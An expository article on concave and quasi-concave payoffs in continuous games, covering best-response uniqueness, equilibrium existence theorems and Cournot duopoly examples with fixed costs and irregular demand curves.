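# Concave payoffs, unique best responses and unique equilibria in games with continuous strategies

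## What concavity does for a single player's choice

In many games, each player chooses one or more numbers, such as a firm's output, a shop's price or a bidder's bid. There are too many options to compare one by one, so the usual method is calculus, which examines only small changes. If a payoff is concave, which roughly means that each further step in the same direction adds no more than the step before, then a choice that no small change improves is the best choice of all. Concavity also helps to prove that a game has an equilibrium, but it does not guarantee that the equilibrium is unique.

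### The game and its equilibria

A continuous game, as Sakos (2025) defines it in *Foundations of Variational Inequalities*, has a finite number n of players. Each player i picks a strategy sᵢ from a strategy set Sᵢ of numbers or vectors and receives a payoff uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ), a number that varies continuously with sᵢ and with s₋ᵢ, the strategies of everyone else. A strategy profile s lists one strategy for each player.

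A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff available against fixed strategies of the others. A Nash equilibrium is a profile s* in which every player's strategy is a best response to the rest:

uᵢ(s*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s*₋ᵢ) for every player i and every sᵢ in Sᵢ.

Suppose two partners choose efforts x and y between 0 and 10, and each one's effort makes the other's more productive. The first partner's payoff is (4 + y)x − x² and the second's is (4 + x)y − y². For fixed y, the first partner's payoff is highest at x = (4 + y)/2. Similarly, the second partner's best response to x is y = (4 + x)/2. Both conditions hold only at x = y = 4, where each partner gets 16. If one partner alone switches to 3 or 5, that partner's payoff falls to 15.

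### Concave, strictly concave, quasi-concave

Now fix what the others do and write u(x) for one player's payoff as a function of that player's own strategy. Assume that the strategy set is convex, so that it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its members. The point (1 − t)x + ty, with t between 0 and 1, lies a fraction t of the way from x to y. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, define convex functions by an inequality at such points, and concave functions are the same thing upside down. A payoff is concave if

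u((1 − t)x + ty) ≥ (1 − t)u(x) + t u(y).

The function min(x, 2), which rises to 2 and then stays there, is concave but not strictly concave. Its values at x = 1 and x = 3 are 1 and 2, and its value at the midpoint is 2, which is more than their average of 1.5. Between x = 3 and x = 5 the function is flat, so its value at the midpoint only equals the average.

Strict concavity rules out such ties. It requires, for x ≠ y and 0 < t < 1,

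u((1 − t)x + ty) > (1 − t)u(x) + t u(y).

The payoff 6x − x² meets this condition. For example, it equals 5 at both x = 1 and x = 5, and 9 at the midpoint, x = 3.

Quasi-concavity asks for much less. The payoff in between must only reach the lower of the two end values:

u((1 − t)x + ty) ≥ min{u(x), u(y)}.

The function x³ is quasi-concave but not concave. It equals 0 at x = 0 and 8 at x = 2. At the midpoint, x = 1, it equals 1, which is above the lower of those two values, as quasi-concavity allows, but below their average of 4, which concavity rules out.

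A smooth function of one variable is concave exactly when its second derivative is never positive, and it is strictly concave if its second derivative is negative everywhere. A strictly concave function can still have a zero second derivative at some point, as −x⁴ does at x = 0. Each partner's payoff has a second derivative of −2 in their own effort, so it is strictly concave in that effort.

A player's payoff needs to be concave only in that player's own strategy. If both partners raise their efforts together, from (0, 0) to (1, 3) to (2, 6), the first partner's payoff rises from 0 to 6 to 16. The second increase is larger than the first, so the payoff is not concave in the two efforts jointly. This doesn't affect the first partner's choice, because neither partner can change both efforts.

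### Why small changes are enough

A strategy x is a local maximum of u if no strategy sufficiently close to it gives more, and a global maximum, hence a best response, if no strategy at all gives more. For a concave payoff on a convex set the two coincide. Suppose some strategy y, however far away, beats x by d = u(y) − u(x) > 0. Move a fraction t of the way from x to y. Convexity of the set makes the new strategy available, and concavity of the payoff gives

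u(x + t(y − x)) ≥ (1 − t)u(x) + t u(y) = u(x) + td.

The gain is at least t times d, however small t is. Some strategies arbitrarily close to x therefore beat x, so x is not a local maximum. In the example 6x − x², the strategy 3 beats the strategy 1 by 4. Moving one hundredth of the way from 1 to 3, to 1.02, raises the payoff from 5 to 5.0796, and this gain of 0.0796 exceeds the lower bound of 0.04. Boyd and Vandenberghe state the corresponding result for minimisation, that any locally optimal point of a convex problem is globally optimal.

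The shape of the strategy set matters as much as the shape of the payoff. Suppose the payoff is still 6x − x², but the strategies between 1 and 2 are unavailable, as if a workshop had to stay small or take on a whole second shift. Then 1 is a local maximum with a payoff of 5, because the only strategies near it are smaller and give lower payoffs, even though 3 still gives 9.

A local Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile from which no player can gain by a sufficiently small change in their own strategy, though a larger change might raise their payoff. If all strategy sets are convex and each player's payoff is concave in their own strategy, every local Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. This follows from applying the argument above to each player.

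Strict concavity makes the best response unique. If two different strategies both reached the maximum payoff m, their midpoint would give more than m, which is impossible. Under plain concavity, several strategies can reach the maximum, as min(x, 2) shows, but Yu notes in *Convex Sets and Concave Functions* that the maximizing strategies still form a convex set.

Strict concavity does not ensure that a maximum exists. The payoff −1/x on all x ≥ 1 is strictly concave, but it increases towards zero without reaching it. On the interval from 0 to 1, a payoff that equals 2x − x² for x < 1 and drops to 0 at x = 1 is also strictly concave, but no strategy is best, because every strategy below 1 gives a lower payoff than a slightly higher one. The standard assumptions that exclude these cases are that the strategy set is compact, which for sets of numbers or vectors means closed and bounded, and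 that the payoff is continuous. A continuous function on a non-empty compact set attains its maximum.

Concavity also improves the first-order condition of calculus. For a number in the interior of an interval the condition is u′(x) = 0. In general it reads

∇u(x)·(y − x) ≤ 0 for every y in the strategy set,

where ∇u(x) is the gradient, the vector of slopes, and the dot is the inner product. In words, the payoff has no positive slope in any direction the player may move. With 6x − x² on the interval from 0 to 2, the slope at 2 is still positive, but the player can only move down from there, so 2 satisfies the condition.

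Any best response with a differentiable payoff satisfies it, concave or not, since a positive slope towards some y would make a small step that way profitable. Concavity supplies the converse. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so

u(y) ≤ u(x) + ∇u(x)·(y − x) ≤ u(x),

and no y beats x. Call a profile at which all players satisfy the condition a first-order point. Sakos adds the players' separate conditions into a single inequality, known as a variational inequality, and proves that with convex strategy sets and payoffs concave in own strategy its solutions are exactly the Nash equilibria. For the partners this reduces an endless comparison of deviations to two linear equations, 4 + y − 2x = 0 and 4 + x − 2y = 0.

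### How far quasi-concavity gets

Many payoffs rise to a single peak and then fall without being concave. These payoffs are quasi-concave, which means that for any payoff level a, the set of strategies that yield at least a is convex. The best responses are the strategies that yield the highest available payoff, so they also form a convex set, which is the property that existence proofs need.

A local maximum of a quasiconcave function need not be a global maximum. Border (2019), in *Quasiconvex Functions I*, gives the example of a function that is 0 for x ≤ 0 and equal to x for x ≥ 0. The point −1 is a local maximum because the function is also 0 at all nearby points, but it is larger at any positive x. The earlier proof fails here because a small move towards a better strategy need not raise the payoff.

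The function x³ has no flat stretch, but it can satisfy the first-order condition at a point that is not even a local maximum. Its slope is zero at x = 0, so the condition holds there, yet a player who moves from 0 to 0.1 gains 0.001.

Several stronger conditions fix one problem or the other. Border defines explicit and strict versions of quasi-concavity and proves what each implies. Calderón and Cotrina (2023) define pseudo-convexity in *The generalized Nash game proposed by Rosen*. Its mirror image, pseudo-concavity, makes the first-order condition sufficient by definition. In the table, z is any point strictly between two different strategies x and y, and the last column applies to differentiable payoffs.

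| Payoff | Requirement | Is a local maximum global? | At most one maximum? | Is the first-order condition sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-concave | u(z) ≥ min{u(x), u(y)} | No | No | No |
| Explicitly quasi-concave | Quasi-concave, and u(z) > u(x) whenever u(y) > u(x) | Yes | No | No |
| Strictly quasi-concave | u(z) > min{u(x), u(y)} | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pseudo-concave | u(y) ≤ u(x) whenever ∇u(x)·(y − x) ≤ 0 | Yes | No | Yes |
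| Concave | u(z) at least the weighted average of u(x) and u(y) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strictly concave | u(z) above that average | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The cube is strictly quasi-concave, so its row ends in "no". Invex functions, which appear in work on adversarial training, relax concavity in another way.

### Why a strictly concave player never mixes

So far the others' strategies were fixed. They may instead be random. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's strategies, while a pure strategy is a single one chosen for certain, and in a mixed profile the players randomise independently of one another. If the others play the combination yₖ with probability pₖ, a player who chooses x expects

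U(x) = Σₖ pₖ u(x, yₖ).

Each term in U is strictly concave in x. Strict inequalities still hold when they are multiplied by positive weights and added, so U is strictly concave too. The same is true when the other players draw from a continuum and the sum becomes an integral. U therefore has at most one maximum. The payoff from a mixed strategy is the average of U over the strategies it may select, and any probability placed away from the maximum lowers that average.

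If a player's payoff is strictly concave in their own strategy, replacing a lottery over strategies with its mean gives them a strictly higher expected payoff, whatever the other players do. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which Boyd and Vandenberghe present as the extension of the basic convexity inequality to random variables.

Suppose two friends each pick a point on a road that runs from −5 to 5, without being able to talk, and each friend's payoff is minus the squared distance between them, −(x − y)². One friend believes that the other will be at −3 or 3 with equal probability. Standing at 0 gives a certain payoff of −9. Standing at 3 gives 0 or −36, an average of −18, and tossing a coin between −3 and 3 also averages −18. The only best response is 0. In any game where each player's payoff is strictly concave in their own strategy, choosing the mean of a lottery gives a higher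 expected payoff than playing the lottery, so all Nash equilibria are in pure strategies. Strict concavity is essential because a lottery and its mean give the same expected payoff when the payoff is linear in x.

Strictly quasi-concave payoffs do not guarantee a unique best response to a mixed strategy, because an average of quasi-concave functions need not be quasi-concave. Suppose the friends' payoff is instead 1/(1 + |x − y|), which is strictly quasi-concave in x and has a single peak at x = y. If the other friend tosses a coin between −3 and 3, a player's expected payoff is the average of a curve that peaks at −3 and one that peaks at 3. This average has two peaks, with a value of 4/7, or about 0.57, at −3 and at 3, and only 0.25 at 0. The player therefore has two best responses, and any lottery between them does equally well. So it is a Nash equilibrium for each friend to toss a coin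 between −3 and 3, even though each would have a unique best response to any pure strategy of the other.

### When an equilibrium exists

Solving two equations gave the partners' equilibrium, but showing that an equilibrium exists in a general game requires a theorem. Wolitzky (2024), in *Fundamental Solution Concepts*, states the standard theorem, named after Debreu, Fan and Glicksberg. A game has a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies if every strategy set is non-empty, convex and compact, and each player's payoff is continuous in the whole strategy profile and quasi-concave in that player's own strategy.

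The proof turns equilibrium into a fixed point. To each profile s assign the set F(s) of all profiles made up of best responses to s. A Nash equilibrium is a profile that belongs to its own set, so that s is in F(s). Kakutani's theorem guarantees such a point if the profiles form a non-empty, compact, convex set and F has three properties, each of which Blume, in *Nash Equilibrium*, checks:

- F(s) is never empty, because a continuous payoff on a compact set has a maximum.
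- F(s) is convex, because payoffs are quasi-concave in own strategy.
- F has a closed graph, meaning that limits of best responses are best responses to the limit. If some strategy r did strictly better than the limit of a sequence of best responses, continuity would make r better than the members of the sequence too, from some point on, and they would not have been best responses.

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, used this idea before the general theorem was proved. His games had finitely many pure strategies, and players chose probabilities over them. He said that one profile "counters" another if each of its strategies is a best response to the other profile, and he called a profile that counters itself an equilibrium point. Park (2011) recounts in *A History of the Nash Equilibrium Theorem in the Fixed Point Theory* that Kakutani published his theorem in 1941 to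 simplify earlier proofs by von Neumann. Debreu generalised Nash's result in 1952, and Fan and Glicksberg extended Kakutani's theorem to more general spaces in the same year. Fan gave the formulation with quasi-concave payoffs in 1966.

If the convexity requirement fails, a game may have no pure equilibrium. Suppose the first of the two friends on the road now wants to avoid the second. The avoider's payoff is (x − y)², and the pursuer's is still −(x − y)². The pursuer's best response is to stand where the avoider stands. The avoider's best response is the end of the road farther from the pursuer, or either end if the pursuer is at 0. In that last case, the set of best responses contains only −5 and 5, so it is not convex. The game has no pure equilibrium because the avoider wants to leave whenever the pursuer has caught up.

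Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, proved that a game with continuous payoffs and compact strategy sets always has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, whatever the shape of the payoffs and even if it has no equilibrium in pure strategies. A player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities, and linear functions are quasi-concave, so the set of mixed best responses is convex. Kakutani's original theorem covers only finite-dimensional sets, and the set of distributions over a continuum is infinite-dimensional. Glicksberg therefore approximated this set by finite-dimensional pieces, applied Kakutani's theorem to a slightly enlarged best-response map on each piece, and let the enlargement shrink to zero. In the road example, the avoider chooses −5 or 5 with equal probability. The pursuer's payoff is strictly concave, so the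 pursuer does not mix and stands at the mean, 0.

Both theorems require continuity, and Wolitzky points out that many auctions and contests lack it and need later results. Quasi-concavity is sufficient for a pure equilibrium but not necessary. *Methodologies for Analyzing Equilibria in Wireless Games* (Lasaulce, Debbah and Altman, 2009) describes radio transmitters that each choose a power level, with a payoff equal to a measure of successful transmission divided by power. These payoffs are quasi-concave. Adding a price term proportional to power breaks quasi-concavity, because a sum of quasi-concave functions need not be quasi-concave. The modified game still has a pure equilibrium because it is supermodular, meaning that a transmitter gains more from raising its power when the others raise theirs. A 1979 theorem of Topkis shows that such games have a pure equilibrium without requiring any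 concavity.

### Four separate questions

For any game, we can ask whether a local best response is global, whether the best response is unique, whether a pure equilibrium exists, and whether that equilibrium is the only one. The first two questions concern one player at a time and the last two concern all the players together. The answers can differ within a single game. The pursuer on the road has a unique best response to every position of the avoider, but a local best response for the avoider may not be global. When the pursuer is at 1, the avoider gets 16 at the end at 5, which is more than at any nearby point, but would get 36 at the end at −5.

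The two friends who want to meet have payoffs −(x − y)². Each friend's payoff is strictly concave in their own position, each has exactly one best response, and pure equilibria exist. But each friend's best response is to stand where the other stands, so meeting at any point on the road is an equilibrium. Lasaulce and colleagues knew of no general uniqueness theorem for quasi-concave games. For concave games, they used a condition that J. B. Rosen published in 1965, which restricts how all the players' payoff slopes change together.

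## Firms choosing output, with and without fixed costs

When two firms sell the same product, each one's output lowers the price both receive. Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed this situation in 1838. Economists call a market in which firms choose their outputs simultaneously a Cournot oligopoly, or a Cournot duopoly if there are only two firms. In the simplest version, profits are strictly concave and there is exactly one equilibrium. A fixed cost can add or remove equilibria without changing the slope of profit at any positive output. With some demand curves, there is no pure equilibrium.

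### The linear duopoly

Write q for a firm's own output and Y for its rival's. The price is 14 minus total output and each unit costs 2 to make, the numbers that Sakos uses to illustrate a continuous game. The firm's profit is

u(q, Y) = (14 − q − Y)q − 2q = (12 − Y)q − q².

The slope of profit in q is 12 − Y − 2q, and the second derivative is −2, so profit is strictly concave in own output. Setting the slope to zero gives the unique best response

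q = (12 − Y)/2,

or zero if the rival produces 12 or more. A firm cuts its output by half a unit for each unit that its rival adds. Since 12 − Y equals 2q at the best response, the profit there is q².

If both firms produce, their outputs must satisfy both best-response equations, and the only solution is 4 each. If one firm produced nothing, the other would produce 6, and the idle firm would then want to produce 3. So (4, 4) is the only equilibrium. The price is 6 and each firm earns 16. A single firm would produce 6, sell at 8 and earn 36. The two firms earn less than this together because neither considers how its output reduces the other's revenue.

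The formula gives a negative price once total output passes 14, but real prices stop at zero. With that floor, profit is no longer concave. If the rival produces 4, the slope of profit is −12 just before the firm's own output reaches 10 and −2 just after, and the slope of a concave function never increases. Profit still rises to one peak and then falls, so it is quasi-concave, and the best responses are the same as before. *On Cournot Oligopolies with a Biconcave Price Function* (Von Mouche, 2025) proves that replacing negative prices with zero never changes the set of equilibria, provided that each firm's cost is lowest only at zero output. The floor matters more when firms are unsure about demand.

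### Adding a fixed cost

Suppose that a firm must also pay F, perhaps the rent of a plant, if it produces anything at all. Its profit is (12 − Y)q − q² − F at any positive output and 0 at zero output. (A cost that the firm owes whether or not it produces would lower every payoff equally and change no decision.)

At positive outputs, the fixed cost lowers profit by F but leaves the slope at 12 − Y − 2q and the second derivative at −2. Profit at zero output is unchanged. With F = 20 and a rival output of 4, the firm gets 0 if it stays closed, −8 if it produces 2 and −4 if it produces 4. Profit falls and then rises, so it isn't even quasi-concave. It is also discontinuous at zero, but a best response still exists because profit at zero is 0, which is above the −20 that profit approaches as output shrinks to zero.

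The best positive output is (12 − Y)/2, as before, and it now earns ((12 − Y)/2)² − F. This is negative if

Y > 12 − 2√F.

Beyond that threshold, the firm is better off closing. At the threshold, it is indifferent between closing and producing √F, so its best response jumps from √F to zero.

Only a few profiles can be equilibria. If both firms produce in equilibrium, both slope conditions hold, so the outputs are (4, 4). If only one produces, it produces 6.

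With F = 5, a firm closes only if its rival produces more than about 7.53. No firm would produce that much, since even a firm alone in the market produces only 6. If one firm produces 6, an idle rival can earn 9 − 5 = 4 by producing 3. This rules out the profiles with one active firm and leaves (4, 4) as the only equilibrium.

With F = 10 the threshold is about 5.68, which lies between 4 and 6. A firm whose rival produces 4 stays open and earns a profit of 6. If the rival produces 6, the firm could earn at best 9 − 10 = −1, so it stays closed. Therefore (4, 4), (6, 0) and (0, 6) are all equilibria. Each firm would most like to be the only one open, with a profit of 26.

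With F = 20 the threshold is about 3.06. At (4, 4) each firm loses 4, so either one would gain by closing. The only equilibria left are those with one firm open, and that firm earns 16.

| Fixed cost F | Rival output above which a firm closes | Profit of each firm at (4, 4) | Best profit from opening against a rival output of 6 | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 16 | 9 | (4, 4) |
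| 5 | 7.53 | 11 | 4 | (4, 4) |
| 10 | 5.68 | 6 | −1 | (4, 4), (6, 0), (0, 6) |
| 20 | 3.06 | −4 | −11 | (6, 0), (0, 6) |

(4, 4) is an equilibrium when F is at most 16, and the one-firm profiles are equilibria when F is between 9 and 36. When F is above 36, even a firm producing alone cannot cover the fixed cost.

With F = 20, the profile (4, 4) is still a local Nash equilibrium. The slope of each firm's profit is zero and the second derivative is negative, so any small change in output increases the firm's loss. A firm can do better only by cutting its output to zero. Zero output is also a local maximum for any positive F, because a closed firm that starts to produce a tiny amount pays the whole fixed cost and earns almost no revenue. Even (0, 0) is a local equilibrium when F = 5, although either firm could earn 31 by opening and producing 6.

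Without concavity a firm may also randomise, which a player with a strictly concave payoff never does. With F = 20, there is a mixed equilibrium in which each firm opens with probability of about 0.68 and produces √20 ≈ 4.47 if it opens. The rival's expected output is then at the threshold, so opening and closing both give an expected profit of zero.

### Markets with no pure equilibrium

The linear duopoly has at least one pure equilibrium for every value of F, but this depends on the demand curve being straight. *On the Existence of Cournot Equilibrium* (Novshek 1984) gives two examples of markets with bent demand curves and no pure equilibrium.

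In his first example the firms are identical. A firm that produces q > 0 pays 10 + q, and a closed firm pays nothing. For a total output Q the price is

- 100 − 4Q, for Q up to 0.25;
- 527 − 1712Q, from 0.25 to 0.3;
- 14 − 2Q, from 0.3 to 7;
- 0 beyond that.

These pieces join continuously. The price is at least 99 for outputs up to 0.25, but it falls to 13.4 by an output of 0.3.

A firm alone in this market has two sensible plans. The more profitable is to restrict output to 0.25 and sell at 99, which earns 14.5 after costs. The other is to produce 3.25 and sell at 7.5, which earns 11.125. A second firm cannot also sell at the high price, since any sizeable extra output makes the price collapse, but it can serve the mass market. Its best response to 0.25 is 3.125, which lowers the price to 7.25 and earns the second firm about 9.5. The first firm then loses money and closes. The second firm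 is now alone, so it cuts its output to 0.25, and the first firm wants to come back.

Novshek's proof that there is no equilibrium holds for two or more firms. Let Y be the total output of a firm's rivals. If Y is less than about 0.037, the firm's best response is to bring total output up to 0.25. When Y reaches about 0.037, the best response jumps to more than 3, and it then declines along the line 3.25 − Y/2. When Y reaches about 2.03, the best response drops from √5, about 2.24, to zero. Wherever the best response is positive, it is larger than Y, so an active firm must produce more than all the others combined. Two firms cannot both do this. There cannot be just one active firm either, because it would produce 0.25 and an idle firm would then enter.

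The fixed cost in this example makes the cost functions non-convex, and economists already knew that this could destroy equilibrium. Novshek thought his second example less familiar. It has two firms with no fixed costs and constant unit costs, 881/800 = 1.10125 for the high-cost firm and 381/400 = 0.9525 for the low-cost firm. The price is

- 2 − Q, for Q up to 0.99;
- (8219 − 19Q)/8119, from 0.99 to 100/19, or about 5.263;
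- 10019/19 − 100Q, from there to 100.19/19, or about 5.273;
- 0 beyond that.

As output rises, the price falls steadily from 2 to 1.01, then declines only slightly, to 1 at an output of 5.263, and then drops to zero almost at once.

On the long level stretch the price is below the high-cost firm's unit cost, so it competes only on the steep first part. Its best response is (0.89875 − Y)/2, where Y is its rival's output, or zero if Y exceeds 0.89875. The low-cost firm earns a margin of 0.0475 per unit on the level stretch, so it chooses between a very large output at that margin and a small output at a higher one. Alone, it earns about 0.274 from the small output and 0.25 from the large one. As the high-cost firm produces more, the profit from the small output falls faster. When the high-cost firm produces 21/400 = 0.0525, both outputs earn the low-cost firm about 0.2475, and its best response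 jumps up from 0.4975 to about 5.21.

On a graph with the high-cost firm's output on the horizontal axis and the low-cost firm's on the vertical, an equilibrium is a point where the two best-response curves cross. The high-cost firm produces exactly 0.0525 only if its rival produces 0.79375. This is inside the gap in the low-cost firm's curve, between 0.4975 and 5.21, so the high-cost firm's curve passes through the gap without touching the other. Repeated best responses never converge. If the high-cost firm produces nothing, the low-cost firm produces 0.52375. The high-cost firm then produces 0.1875, the low-cost firm jumps to about 5.08, and the high-cost firm produces nothing again.

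The game lacks a pure equilibrium only because the two firms have different costs. Two high-cost firms would have an equilibrium in which each produces about 0.3. Two low-cost firms would have infinitely many equilibria, because they could split an output of 100/19 in any way that gives each at least 0.0525.

Uncertainty can produce the same kind of gap without an unusual demand curve. *On the existence of Bayesian Cournot equilibrium* (Einy, Haimanko and colleagues, 2010) describes a duopoly with linear demand and constant unit costs. With probability 1/4 the market is large and the price is 1 − Q/4, and with probability 3/4 it is small and the price is 1 − Q. The price cannot fall below zero. One firm knows the size of the market. Its unit cost is 2 in the large market, where it therefore produces nothing, and 0.01 in the small one. The other firm has a unit cost of 0.01 in both and must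 choose its output without knowing the size.

If prices could go negative, this game would have a unique equilibrium, with the informed firm producing 0.2475 in the small market and the uninformed firm producing 0.495. With the floor at zero, the uninformed firm can do better by producing 1.92, which sells at a price of zero if the market turns out to be small and 0.52 if it is large. This raises its expected profit from about 0.20 to about 0.23. But the informed firm then stops producing, and when it does, the uninformed firm prefers a modest output again. The uninformed firm's profit is quasi-concave in each market, but its expected profit, a weighted average of the two, has two peaks, like the averaged payoff of the friends on the road.

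### Which way the best responses jump

Concavity rules out all of these cases. Novshek cites a 1977 theorem of Szidarovszky and Yakowitz that an equilibrium exists if all firms have convex costs and the inverse demand function, which gives the price at each total output, is concave wherever the price is positive. Under these conditions, each firm's profit is concave over the relevant outputs. Several other theorems do not require concave profits. They allow best responses to jump, but only in one direction, and show that such jumps cannot make the best-response curves pass each other without meeting.

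The oldest of these results is McManus's 1964 proof that an equilibrium exists if all firms have the same continuous, increasing and convex cost function and total revenue is bounded. The demand curve must slope downward but can otherwise have any shape. Novshek credits this type of theorem to both McManus and Roberts and Sonnenschein, whose paper is *On the existence of Cournot equilibrium without concave profit functions* (1976).

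We can see why by treating a firm as choosing the market's total output, given what its rivals produce. If the rivals produce one more unit, the firm's own output is one unit smaller at any given total. Raising the total further is then more attractive, because the resulting fall in price applies to fewer of the firm's own units and, with convex costs, its extra units cost no more than before. The firm's preferred total therefore never falls when its rivals expand. This means its own output can fall by at most as much as theirs rises, so it can jump up but never down as theirs rises.

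In a symmetric equilibrium with n firms, each firm's output equals the average output of the others, Y/(n − 1). On a graph of a firm's best response against Y, this average is a straight line rising from the origin. The best response starts on or above the line and ends below it. Because the best response can only jump upward, it cannot jump from above the line to below it. It must therefore meet the line, and the point where they meet is an equilibrium.

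A fixed cost breaks this argument because it makes best responses jump down. In the linear duopoly with F = 20, a firm's best response drops from 4.47 to 0 when the other firm's output reaches 3.06. The best response therefore never equals the other firm's output, so there is no symmetric equilibrium. With F = 10, the drop happens at 5.68, above the output of 4 at which the two are equal, so the symmetric equilibrium remains.

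Novshek's own theorem covers downward jumps. It allows firms to differ and permits almost any cost function, including one with fixed costs. Costs must not fall as output rises, and they may jump only in ways that leave each firm with a best response. The main restriction is on the inverse demand function P. It must be continuous, twice continuously differentiable and strictly decreasing until the price reaches zero at some finite output, and before that point it must satisfy

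P′(Q) + Q P″(Q) ≤ 0.

This is equivalent to requiring that a firm's marginal revenue, the extra revenue from one more unit, never rises when its rivals produce more. Any concave inverse demand function satisfies this requirement. In the linear duopoly the left-hand side is −1, which is why an equilibrium existed at every level of F.

If a firm's marginal revenue falls as its rivals produce more, its best response never rises with their output. Suppose that a firm prefers 5 units to 3 when rival output is high. When rival output is lower, the two extra units bring in at least as much revenue and cost the same, so the firm cannot strictly prefer 3. This comparison doesn't depend on the shape of the cost function, so the result also holds with fixed costs.

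To find an equilibrium, Novshek starts from a total output Q so large that no firm wants to produce, and then lowers it. For each Q, he finds the output a firm would choose if that output were part of the total. In the linear duopoly without a fixed cost, a firm's output q must be the best response to the other firm's output, Q − q, which gives q = 12 − Q. The two outputs add up to Q when 24 − 2Q = Q, so Q = 8.

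With F = 20, a firm's output must be either zero or at least 4.47, so neither firm can produce until Q falls to about 7.53. If both firms then started to produce, their combined output would be 8.94, which is more than Q, so one firm starts and the other stays at zero. As Q falls further, the active firm's output, 12 − Q, rises until it equals Q at Q = 6, giving the equilibrium (6, 0). In more complicated markets the procedure may get stuck. Novshek then reverses direction and adjusts only one firm, and he shows that the sum of the outputs must then equal Q at some point.

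He also proves that the demand condition can hardly be weakened. If it fails at an output that could be some firm's best choice, meaning one that brings in more revenue than any smaller output when rivals' output is held fixed, then the market has no pure equilibrium for some number of firms with permissible cost functions. His example has one firm whose best response rises slightly with rivals' output and many tiny firms that each produce either a fixed small amount or nothing. There is no equilibrium because total output is slightly too low with a certain number of tiny firms producing and too high with one more.

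None of this guarantees a unique equilibrium. The linear duopoly with F = 10 satisfies Novshek's condition and has three equilibria. Von Mouche presents a theorem of Ewerhart that does imply uniqueness and covers Novshek's demand condition as one case. In that case, the theorem also requires costs to be smooth even at zero output, which rules out a fixed cost, and to satisfy P′(Q) − c″(q) < 0 for any firm's output q up to the total Q. Marginal cost may fall as a firm's output rises, but only more slowly than the price falls as total output rises.

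Upward jumps are harmless for a different reason in supermodular games, which economists also call games of strategic complements. The games played by the radio transmitters and by the two partners who choose efforts are examples. If each partner must incur a fixed cost of 10 to make any effort, the best payoff from working is ((4 + y)/2)² − 10, where y is the other's effort. Working is therefore worthwhile only if y is at least about 2.32, and at that point the best response jumps from 0 to about 3.16. The game has two pure equilibria, one in which neither partner works and one in which both choose 4. With a fixed cost of 20, only the first remains, but the game has at least one pure equilibrium whatever the fixed cost.

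This follows from Tarski's fixed point theorem. In the simplest case, a function f from a closed interval to itself that never decreases has a point where f(x) = x, even if f has many jumps. To prove it, let s be the least upper bound of all points x at which f(x) ≥ x. Each of these points is at most s, so f(s) ≥ f(x) ≥ x. This makes f(s) an upper bound too, and so f(s) ≥ s. Applying f to both sides gives f(f(s)) ≥ f(s), so f(s) is also one of these points and cannot exceed s. Therefore f(s) = s. The general theorem covers lists of strategies for any number of players, and Topkis's existence theorem for supermodular games uses the same kind of monotonicity.

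In Novshek's markets outputs are strategic substitutes, since each firm produces less when the others produce more. With two firms, Tarski's theorem can still be used to prove that an equilibrium exists, as Einy and colleagues explain in their survey of this approach. If one firm raises its output, the other lowers its own, and the first firm's best response is to produce more, so applying the two best responses in turn gives an increasing function. This argument fails with three firms, and existence proofs instead rely on a theorem that Kukushkin published in 1994 and the fact that each firm cares only about its rivals' total output. Amir showed in 1996 that outputs are strategic substitutes whenever the inverse demand function is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm is concave.

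### Firms that know only nearby demand

So far, any profitable deviation, however large, has ruled out a profile as an equilibrium. But real firms may not know the whole demand curve. A firm can learn from small experiments how its sales respond near its current price or output, but it may have no idea what a large change would do. For such firms, a local equilibrium might be a reasonable prediction even if some large change would raise profit.

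Economists took up this idea because Roberts and Sonnenschein had shown in 1977 that standard assumptions about consumers and technology do not guarantee an equilibrium among firms with market power. In response, Bonanno and Zeeman (1985), in *Limited knowledge of demand and oligopoly equilibria*, proved an existence theorem that places no restriction on the shape of demand, and applied it to firms with differentiated products. Every firm makes a positive profit in the equilibrium they find. Canning and Jin (2004), in *Price Setting General Equilibrium with Intermediate Goods*, point out that the theorem still requires differentiable demand and establishes only a first-order equilibrium, their name for a first-order point.

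First-order points exist under weak conditions. Suppose each firm chooses its output from a closed interval, and consider a rule that moves each output by the slope of that firm's profit with respect to its own output, or to the nearest end of the interval if the move would take it outside. When the slopes are continuous, this rule is a continuous map from a compact convex set to itself, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some profile unchanged, and that profile is a first-order point. The argument does not use concavity, but without concavity a slope of zero may mark a minimum of profit instead of a maximum.

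Bonanno's thesis, *Topics in oligopoly* (1985), accordingly treats local and first-order equilibria as separate notions. His article *Oligopoly Equilibria When Firms Have Local Knowledge of Demand* (1988) gives sufficient conditions for a local Nash equilibrium to exist. It also constructs one duopoly with local equilibria but no Nash equilibrium, and another with neither.

The firms in these duopolies set prices, and Canning and Jin report the demand functions of the second one. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the second firm sells 10.5 + 1.9p₁ − 2p₂ as long as p₂ is at most 0.94p₁ + 1/3, and 10 + 0.49p₁ − 0.5p₂ above that. Raising its price by one unit therefore reduces its sales by two units below the kink but by only half a unit above it. The only candidate for an equilibrium lies on the kink, at prices of roughly 12 to 13. With no production costs, the second firm's profit near the candidate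 falls by about 15 per unit of price below the kink and rises by about 4 per unit above it. Its profit is therefore at a local minimum at the candidate, and it would gain from a small price change in either direction.

Rounding off the kink would make demand differentiable and restore a first-order equilibrium, but a firm that ran small price experiments would soon discover that it could do better. Knowing only nearby demand is therefore a reason to accept local maxima, but not other points where the slope of profit is zero, and an outcome in which every firm is at a local maximum need not exist.

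The defence also depends on which large deviation a firm is assumed to overlook. In the linear duopoly with F = 20, both firms lose 4 at (4, 4). Either firm can avoid the loss by closing, and it does not need to know demand to see that closing earns zero. The defence works better for (6, 0) with F = 5, where the idle firm could earn 4 by producing 3 units but, having never sold anything, may not know this.

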